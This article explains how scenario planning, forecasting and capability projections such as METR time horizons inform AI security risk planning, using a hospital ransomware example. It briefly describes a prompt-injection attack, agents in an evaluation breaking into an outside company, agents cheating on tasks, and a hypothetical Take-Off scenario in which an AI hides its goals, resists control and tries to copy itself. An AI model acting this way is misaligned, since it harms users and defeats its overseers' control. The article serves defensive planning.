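# Future Scenarios for AI Security and Their Use in Risk Planning

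## What a scenario is and what AI security covers

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which people work out several accounts of how the future could unfold, then test their decisions against each. American defence researchers began using it in the 1950s, oil companies took it up around 1970, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI security, in its broad sense, covers people who use AI systems to do harm, people who attack AI systems, and AI systems that cause harm on their own.

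Scenarios are useful in AI security because AI models improve faster than institutions can adapt. A hospital needs years to replace its computer network and a parliament needs years to pass a law, while the leading developers release stronger models every few months. Managers and ministers therefore have to commit money and write rules before they know what future models will be able to do.

### Scenario, forecast, threat model, risk estimate

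Suppose that the managers of a regional hospital group worry about ransomware, software with which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. They have read that AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction, are getting better at breaking into networks. Their worry could lead to four quite different documents. (All the numbers are invented.)

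A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, with a probability or a range. For the hospitals, one forecast might be that there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 anyone will be able to download a model that can carry out a complete ransomware attack on a network like theirs. In January 2029 the managers will know whether this happened, and a person who makes many such forecasts builds a record that others can check.

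A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and where the defences are weak. For example, five criminals who want money run a downloaded AI model on rented computers. They enter through the remote-access software that an outside contractor uses to service the scanners, and they reach the backups because the backups are on the same network. This threat model includes no date or probability, but an engineer can start separating the backups right away. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, uses it only for the routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

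A risk estimate gives the likelihood and size of a specified harm. If the managers judge that a successful attack has a 2% chance each year and would cost £20 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × £20 million, or £400,000 a year, which they can compare with the price of insurance. The 2% is the weak point, because they took it from years in which attackers had no such model.

A scenario is a coherent account of how a future could come about, which its writer presents as plausible rather than as a prediction. For example, suppose that in 2027 a developer releases a strong open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Criminals remove its safeguards within weeks, and insurers stop covering hospitals. Then a dozen hospital groups that share one contractor lose their networks in the same week, and the national response team, which had planned for one victim at a time,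 turns most of them away. This scenario is useful even if nobody believes it will happen. The managers can ask what they would do that week and what they would wish they had bought in 2026. The scenario also raises two problems, the missing insurance and the queue for help, that appear in none of the other three documents.

The four tools inform one another. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because it helps people find the right questions to forecast. The hospital managers, for example, might now ask for a forecast of when insurers will pull out, which they had not thought to do before.

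### Deep uncertainty and the kinds of future

Forecasts and risk estimates work well when experts agree on roughly how something behaves, and scenarios are for when they don't. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the main forces at work, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three problems arise in the hospital case, where experts can disagree about whether an AI model's skill in tests leads to more real attacks, how likely such attacks are, and whether a hospital should ever pay a ransom.

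The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for civil servants, goes further. It describes deep uncertainty as a condition in which even the range of possibilities is unknown, and which more data cannot resolve. That is too strong for AI in general, because measurement can answer many narrower questions, such as whether a given model can break into a given test network. The description fits larger questions better. Convergence Analysis collects the evidence for this. In one large survey, AI researchers gave widely differing answers, which shifted with the wording of the question. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on existential risks, subject experts and forecasters with proven records argued for months without coming to agree on the danger from AI. This finding concerns remote and extreme outcomes, and does not make forecasts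 of next year's capabilities worthless.

Deep uncertainty changes the order of work. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, contrasts two sequences. In "predict then act", analysts first ask what future conditions will be, then choose the best decision for those conditions, and finally check how sensitive that decision is to error. In the reverse order, they start with a proposed strategy, look for conditions under which it fails, and revise it. The hospital managers would look for the conditions under which their backup plan fails instead of trying to predict the next attack. An offline copy of the patient records helps against nearly every attack that locks files, whoever wrote the code, but doesn't help against an attack that publishes the records.

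Planners also need words for how far out a future lies. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, gives the usual ones:

- Possible futures might happen, but they may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. An AI system that finds every flaw in every hospital's software within a day belongs here.
- Plausible futures could happen given how people now understand the world to work. The story of the shared contractor is one.
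- Probable futures are likely, usually because they continue a current trend, such as a steady rise in attempted break-ins.
- Preferred futures are the ones that people think ought to happen. Software makers might use AI to repair flaws before criminals find them.

Probable futures are a subset of plausible ones, and plausible futures are a subset of possible ones. Preferred futures can fall into any of these categories, so planners should keep what they want separate from what they expect. Voros treats all these labels as judgements people make at a particular time. His example is the Moon landing, which people considered preposterous long before it happened. Scenario writers mostly work with plausible futures, so they may leave out those that their contemporaries find hard to believe.

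### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND were the first to use scenarios for planning (Millett, 2009, *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*). No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so they had no record from which to calculate how one would start or end. Kahn wrote out hypothetical sequences of events and used them to persuade the US Air Force that some led to far worse outcomes than others. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from their 1967 book, Kahn and Anthony Wiener write that scenarios can supply artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. They also warn against considering only the most likely events, because history keeps producing sequences that most observers would have called implausible.

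Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, had the opposite difficulty. He had plenty of data, and forecasts had been right for years. Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and assumed the oil business would keep growing as before. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) argues that such forecasts fail exactly when a company needs them most, when a major change makes its whole strategy obsolete. Wack instead separated what was already settled from what was still open. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream is certain. His team found an equivalent in oil. No exporting country had both ample reserves and enough ways to spend the income from pumping them fast, so producers would hold back output in their own interest and prices would jump. The team also wrote out what would have to be true for business to continue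 as usual, and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario.

Shell's top managers saw these scenarios, which placed the supply disruption in 1975, in September 1972. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than expected, but the company had some warning. Yet Wack reports that in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that a good document achieves little unless it changes how managers picture the world.

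This is the founder's own account of his success, and later writers are more reserved. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits the Shell team with envisioning the decade's crises "to some extent", and says the method's value lies in something other than prediction. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces how companies had come to rely on the personal authority of well-known scenario practitioners by the mid-1980s. A method can become popular that way even if no one has shown that it improves decisions.

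Wack refused to attach probabilities to scenarios, and most planners in his tradition still refuse. By Millett's account, they argue that a number makes a story look like a prediction, that managers then prepare only for the most likely scenario, and that teams who can agree on what is plausible rarely agree on how likely it is. Millett disagrees, having worked on more than a hundred projects, most of which used a method that calculates probabilities. He argues that without numbers, executives tend to favour the scenario that suits them, and nobody has to explain the beliefs behind a judgement. His probabilities are degrees of belief, which a team revises as evidence arrives.

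Whether to assign likelihoods to scenarios probably depends on the decision. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out, which suits a tool for finding weak spots in many departments' policies. The hospital managers have one budget, so if no purchase protects them in every scenario, they have to choose which scenarios to spend it on. That choice involves some ranking by likelihood, even if they don't write it down.

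### The three roles of AI in security

In the hospital example, the danger comes from people who use AI. A set of scenarios limited to such cases would miss many others, so it helps to sort cases by the role of the AI system.

AI is the *means* when a person uses it to carry out an attack. Fraudsters, for example, now use language models to write deceptive emails fluently in the victim's language. AI is the *target* when somebody attacks the system itself to steal its parameters, corrupt its training data or manipulate its behaviour. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page hands over its user's private data. AI is the *actor* when it causes harm that nobody told it to cause. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The most extreme form of this is loss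 of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

Who can intervene depends on whether AI is the means, the target or the actor. When AI is the means, its developer can restrict access and the victim can strengthen defences. When an AI system is the target, the organisation that runs it has to protect it. When the system is the actor, the burden falls on whoever built it and gave it its permissions, and catching an outside criminal would not solve the problem. Some cases involve more than one role. For example, an attacker who hijacks a hospital's scheduling agent and uses it as a weapon has made it both a target and a means.

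Official categories do not always distinguish between AI as an actor, a means and a target. Under "Security", which an earlier edition called "Safety", the Government Office for Science asks whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. These questions cover AI as an actor and a means, but AI as a target is at best implied. The same document finds that AI-enabled cyberattacks and systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability, so a security scenario need not assume superhuman AI.

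### Forms of scenario

Writers on AI use the word "scenario" for several kinds of document, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another will use it to answer the wrong question.

| Form | Question it answers | What the hospital managers would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario set | In which different futures does a plan have to work? | Several versions of 2030, some with strong downloadable models and some without |
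| Dated storyline | In what order, and how fast, could one future come about? | A month-by-month account from the model's release to the week of the failures |
| Risk pathway | Through which events does a capability turn into harm, and where could someone break the chain? | The route from the contractor's login to the backups to a closed emergency ward |
| Exercise scenario | What would people do with only the information they would have at the time? | An afternoon of staged news reports, with a decision to make about diverting ambulances |
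| Scenario that recommends a course | Which steps would lead to a wanted outcome, or away from a feared one? | A route to 2030 on which hospitals share a response team and keep offline records |

The storyline is closest to Kahn's original idea of a scenario as a sequence of events. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. The set comes from Wack and from Ian Wilson at General Electric. Millett describes how they changed the scenario from a path into an alternative end state. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The first group includes predictive work that Kahn would not have accepted as scenarios, so a document called a scenario may be a forecast.

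Scenarios that recommend a course of action need the most careful reading, because the writer chooses the ending before the steps. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes picking a future worth reaching or avoiding, then asking what sequence of events might lead there, even if the goal is as remote as a world government. Such a scenario can show that a way to reach that future exists, but it is not evidence that anyone will follow it. Convergence Analysis adds a test of whether the outcome is good enough, since a policy that holds the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% a year still leaves about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catastrophe within a century.

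### The working steps

A full scenario project moves from measurement to a plan and then to revision. Few teams carry out every step, and most return to an earlier step at least once. Shell's exploratory scenarios gave its managers nothing to act on, but Wack believed his team had needed them to write the later ones.

1. Measure what AI systems can do now, and under what conditions.
2. Project those measurements forward, with a range for the error.
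3. Pick the factors that matter most and are least certain, and combine them into a set of contrasting futures.
4. Write out one or more of these futures as a dated storyline, to find out whether the steps hold together.
5. Trace the pathway from a capability to a specific harm, and estimate the likelihood of each link where the evidence allows.
6. Rehearse the crisis with the people who would have to handle it.
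7. Turn the results into a plan: levels of capability that trigger safeguards, powers and equipment that a government will need, and duties in law.
8. Choose observable signs of which future is arriving, check the scenarios against events, and revise them. The Government Office for Science published its first AI scenarios in April 2025, from work done in 2023, and replaced them in June 2026.

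## Projecting AI capability from present measurements

A scenario set in December 2027 has to assume something about what AI systems can do by then. Writers usually take a measurement of present systems, work out how fast it has been growing, and decide whether the growth will last. Many start from the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

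### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not distort the result. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated to get its score.

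Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × ln t

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit one model's results. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which *p* equals 80%. For an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1, the 80% horizon is one hour.

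People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the project may need much less time. Finally, a long task has to be one piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

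### Recent values and the 16-hour limit

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of successive models. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

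Estimates for the best models are imprecise because there are too few tasks that these models fail. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. Once a model solves many of those, few tasks remain for estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time, and a few more successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

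That noise affects the estimated growth rate too. Opus 4.6 came out 14 months after o1. Between the two releases, horizons doubled every 3.4 months if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, every 4.8 months if it was 5 hours, and every 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. METR fits its trend to many models, which narrows the range, but a line drawn through the newest point is likely to move.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's tests of public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design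 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

METR also uses measures that do not depend on task length. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten working days to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure, the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on a person or on an AI agent would produce the same amount of improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget.

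METR measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best two sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, from a starting point that volunteers had already optimised heavily.

### The projection formula

If a horizon doubles at a steady rate, its future value is

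H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon now, *t* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months. The 80% horizon is the better starting point at present, because the best 50% horizons have reached the limit of what METR's older tasks can measure.

If the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 and doubles every 7 months, it will double 2.7 times in the 19 months to December 2027 and reach about 20 hours, or half a working week. If it doubles every 4 months, it will double 4.75 times and reach about 83 hours, or two working weeks. An error in the starting value matters less. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and starting from that value would raise both results by 29%.

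The doubling time may also change over time. The table adds one case in which growth slows at the end of 2026 and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both cases are hypothetical, included to show how much the shape of the trend affects the projection.

| Branch | Doubling time | 80% horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 months throughout | 20 hours |
| Bending | 4 months until December 2026, then 7 | 34 hours |
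| Continuing | 4 months throughout | 83 hours |
| Accelerating | 4 months at first, then 10% less for each doubling | 215 hours |

Scenario writers get their slow, continuing and accelerating futures from choices like these. In the accelerating branch, doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. That date should not be taken literally, but it shows why people who agree about today's models can disagree completely about 2029.

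**The slow branches.** METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, argues that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, but they cannot continue to do so once it is a large part of their computing budget. The post still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

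There is also a statistical reason for caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 may reflect this easy stretch, but the growth since o1 does not, because o1 was already past it.

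**The continuing branch.** Models released since 2024 have roughly followed the four-month rate, and METR's November results extend the exponential trend for tasks that a computer can check. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. That comparison cannot rule out a later acceleration.

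The best evidence for the accelerating branch comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If better models speed up the work on their successors, doubling times should shrink.

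Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has its own doubts, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, but that is only one input. The study makes it reasonable to include an accelerating branch, but it is weak support for any particular rate.

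### From clean tasks to real operations

A projected horizon of 83 hours applies to tasks like METR's. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. In a hospital network, by contrast, staff may notice an intruder and respond, one careless command can set off an alarm, and nobody tells the intruder whether a stolen password opens anything important.

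The way developers train models may also contribute to the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models improve fastest on tasks that benchmarks can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

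Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using data the companies published about their internal AI use. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but it had not expected one this large.

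If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, the 83 hours projected for December 2027 would shrink to about two and a half hours of real work, and the 20 hours to 37 minutes. A constant gap would delay the trend by about 20 months without slowing it, since 33-fold is about five doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. But that is a few months of data from one company, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

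Models that could manage only four-minute tasks in 2023 now complete tasks that take a skilled programmer most of a day, and a planner who ignored this would be badly wrong about what an attacker can automate. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform work or threaten lives. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in areas beyond software, such as self-driving and computer use, but at very different absolute levels. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a doubling time of eight months at most, based on tests up to October 2025. A scenario should therefore use a measurement from its own domain wherever one exists.

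How reliable an agent must be also depends on who bears the consequences of failure. A criminal who can try a thousand hospitals does well with an agent that fails nine times in ten, as long as failed attempts take few resources and don't lead the police to him. A hospital that lets an agent manage its drug orders needs it to be right nearly every time. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 80% horizon may therefore understate the danger from attackers and overstate what a defender can safely delegate.

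### How far forecasters differ

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

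Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work at 80% success to one year. No measurement establishes this threshold. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year in the middle of 2029. A median forecast a year earlier therefore depends largely on the trend getting steeper.

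*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) calls this a huge weakness of the method and says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It adds forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast puts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

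This calculation is also more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting point. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it believes was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by about a year, to the spring of 2029. Increasing the doubling time from 5 to 10 months delays it until early 2030. Yet the growth rate is based largely on surveys of Anthropic's employees, and METR regarded similar staff polls in its own study as very weak evidence.

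The three forecasters weighted the methods differently and came to these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All the dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A slowdown like the one Anthropic's chief executive called for in 2026 would push the dates back.

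A large survey of AI researchers gives later median dates for broader achievements: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, as reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). An AI system could replace programmers long before it outperformed people at everything, so the gap between 2027 and 2047 is partly a difference in what people are forecasting. The 90% dates in the table above are 40 years apart even though its authors share a definition, a model and a body of evidence.

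### Using forecasts to structure scenarios

Sarma and colleagues also found that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their review compares expert surveys, prediction markets, extrapolated trends and models based on computing power. It finds that forecasters of all kinds have moved their dates earlier, but that there are few resolved forecasts by which to judge their accuracy. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and few outsiders test the most influential models.

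Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the shift towards earlier dates because independent methods agree on it. But the methods are less independent than they seem, because experts, traders and modellers all watch the same few measurements, including METR's chart. If the chart overstates progress on real work, it could mislead all of them.

It is safer to take figures from the works the review cites than from the review itself, because language models did the primary drafting, although human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. For example, the review takes its 2047 date from what it calls the most recent large survey of experts. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the experts answered it in 2023, before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model.

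The review's main advice is to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one best guess. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends that governments treat AI futures the same way. It also recommends forecasts that depend on a decision, such as how a different investment policy would change a timeline, and concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

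The hospital managers could use that trigger as a rough proxy for what an attacker's agents might do. In the continuing branch, agents complete tasks of 80 hours, or two working weeks, with 80% success in December 2027. In the slow branch, they do so in early 2029. If the tasks agents can complete in real work are consistently 33 times shorter than those on the benchmark, the dates move to about August 2029 and the start of 2032.

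Suppose the managers need two years to rebuild their network and begin in November 2026. They will finish too late for the first date but in time for the other three. Whichever date they believe, they should separate the backups from the network now, because this is quick and protects them during the rebuild.

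## Building a set of contrasting futures

How safe the hospitals are will depend in large part on whether criminals can download the best models, whether hospitals use AI to defend themselves, and whether governments cooperate against attackers. A projection of AI capability doesn't answer these questions, so planners build a set of scenarios, each with a different combination of answers.

The UK Government Office for Science explained how it built both its 2023 and 2026 AI scenario sets, so outsiders can follow most of its choices and argue with them.

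### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began with 27 uncertainties about AI, ranging from the supply of computing power to public opinion. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future value nobody knows: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

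For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either a few large companies control the best systems and sell their use online, or start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The team admitted that such either/or choices are unrealistic, but used them to keep the number of combinations manageable and added detail back when it wrote the stories. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

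The team then compared each outcome with every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose the final five. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government took part in workshops or reviewed drafts. The team worked quickly because the government wanted the scenarios for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the office acknowledges that the team may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

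### How the consistency check works

The check comes from general morphological analysis, a method that Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, credits to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. It suits problems that have many dimensions and can't be quantified. Analysts list the factors and the possible values of each, decide which pairs of values can occur together, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

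Suppose the hospital managers choose three factors for 2030. AI progress either slows or accelerates. The best models are either closed, so that people can use them only through the developer's service, or open, so that anyone can download them. And developers either can or cannot cut off a criminal who uses their best model. That makes eight combinations:

| Progress | Best models | Can developers cut off criminals? | Result |
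|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Closed | Yes | Keep |
| Slows | Closed | No | Keep |
| Slows | Open | Yes | Strike out: contradiction |
| Slows | Open | No | Keep |
| Accelerates | Closed | Yes | Keep |
| Accelerates | Closed | No | Keep |
| Accelerates | Open | Yes | Strike out: contradiction |
| Accelerates | Open | No | Strike out: judged implausible |

A scenario can't combine open models with an effective cut-off, because a criminal who runs a model on his own computers doesn't need the developer's permission. Closed models without an effective cut-off are possible, since criminals can hide behind false identities.

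The last row is less clear. It is logically possible for progress to accelerate while the best models are open. But rapid progress would probably need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which few companies can afford, and those companies would have little reason to give the results away. Five combinations remain if the managers accept this argument, and six if they don't.

In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) distinguishes logical contradictions from empirical constraints, relationships that people judge highly improbable in practice. He also allows normative constraints, which are based on values, if analysts use them carefully and label them clearly. Unlike logical contradictions, empirical judgements can look wrong within a year.

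Checking pairs saves a lot of work when there are many factors. Nine yes/no factors produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values. The office's five factors produce more pairs (40) than combinations (32), but a group can discuss two outcomes more easily than five at once. Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that the check also tests whether people understand the factors in the same way. Two managers who disagree about the last row may find that one takes "open" to mean as good as the best closed model, while the other takes it to mean only nearly as good.

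Ritchey reports that the check can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations. The office's check removed 19 of 32, or 59%. Factors as broad as "safety" and "use" rarely rule each other out, so the experts had more combinations left to vote on.

### What changed in 2026

For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science split labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what happens to their jobs are separate questions. This brought the number of critical uncertainties to six. The office also moved constraints such as computing power from access to capability, and misuse from the 2023 "use" factor to security. The new security scores therefore cover more than the old safety scores, and the two are not directly comparable.

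Each factor now has a scale from 1 to 5. The 2023 scenarios already had such scores, but the office rewrote the ends of the scales to mark what it considers plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and even a security score of 5 allows for some malicious use. The office had to move the low end because AI had already passed it. In 2023 the low end described systems that respond when called on, under human oversight, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

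The office also rewrote all the evidence. It now estimates, for example, that an open-weight model catches up with a closed one about three months after the closed model appears. It describes the reduction from 32 to 13 and the expert vote only as part of the 2023 work. Six factors would give 64 combinations with two outcomes each, or 15,625 with five-point scales. Most of the 2026 scenarios are revisions of the old ones. The office merged two of the old scenarios and added Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

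### Security in the five futures

AI progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. A higher security score means a safer world.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
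| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. The office's own annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, where the main text gives it a 3.

In Slow Burn, AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up because AI also helps them find and fix flaws. Agents sometimes delete emails or documents that their users wanted to keep, and attackers can hijack them. People limit the damage by giving AI systems little access and autonomy.

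Augmented Growth has the highest security score because dangerous incidents push developers to make AI systems more reliable and harder to manipulate. Allied countries agree on safety standards, and AI-assisted defence stops most large attacks. Governments still struggle to confirm who is complying, and they suspect some countries of cheating.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies dominate the market, and AI systems mostly do what their operators intend. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind but still help attackers considerably, and an attack can do more damage because payment systems and other critical infrastructure depend on AI. A country's continued access to the best systems can depend on its political alignment. This counts towards the scores for access and cooperation, and the security score stays at 4, although a British minister might consider it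 a serious security problem.

In Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control. It hides these goals well, and its operators, rushing to stay ahead of China, dismiss warnings and give it control of critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Yet criminals find it difficult to trick this system into helping them, and developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Take-Off scores 1 mainly because AI acts against human control, whereas misuse by people is the main reason Open Frontier scores 2. A single security score doesn't show this difference, so the hospital managers would do better to score misuse and loss of control separately.

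### Why Open Frontier is dangerous

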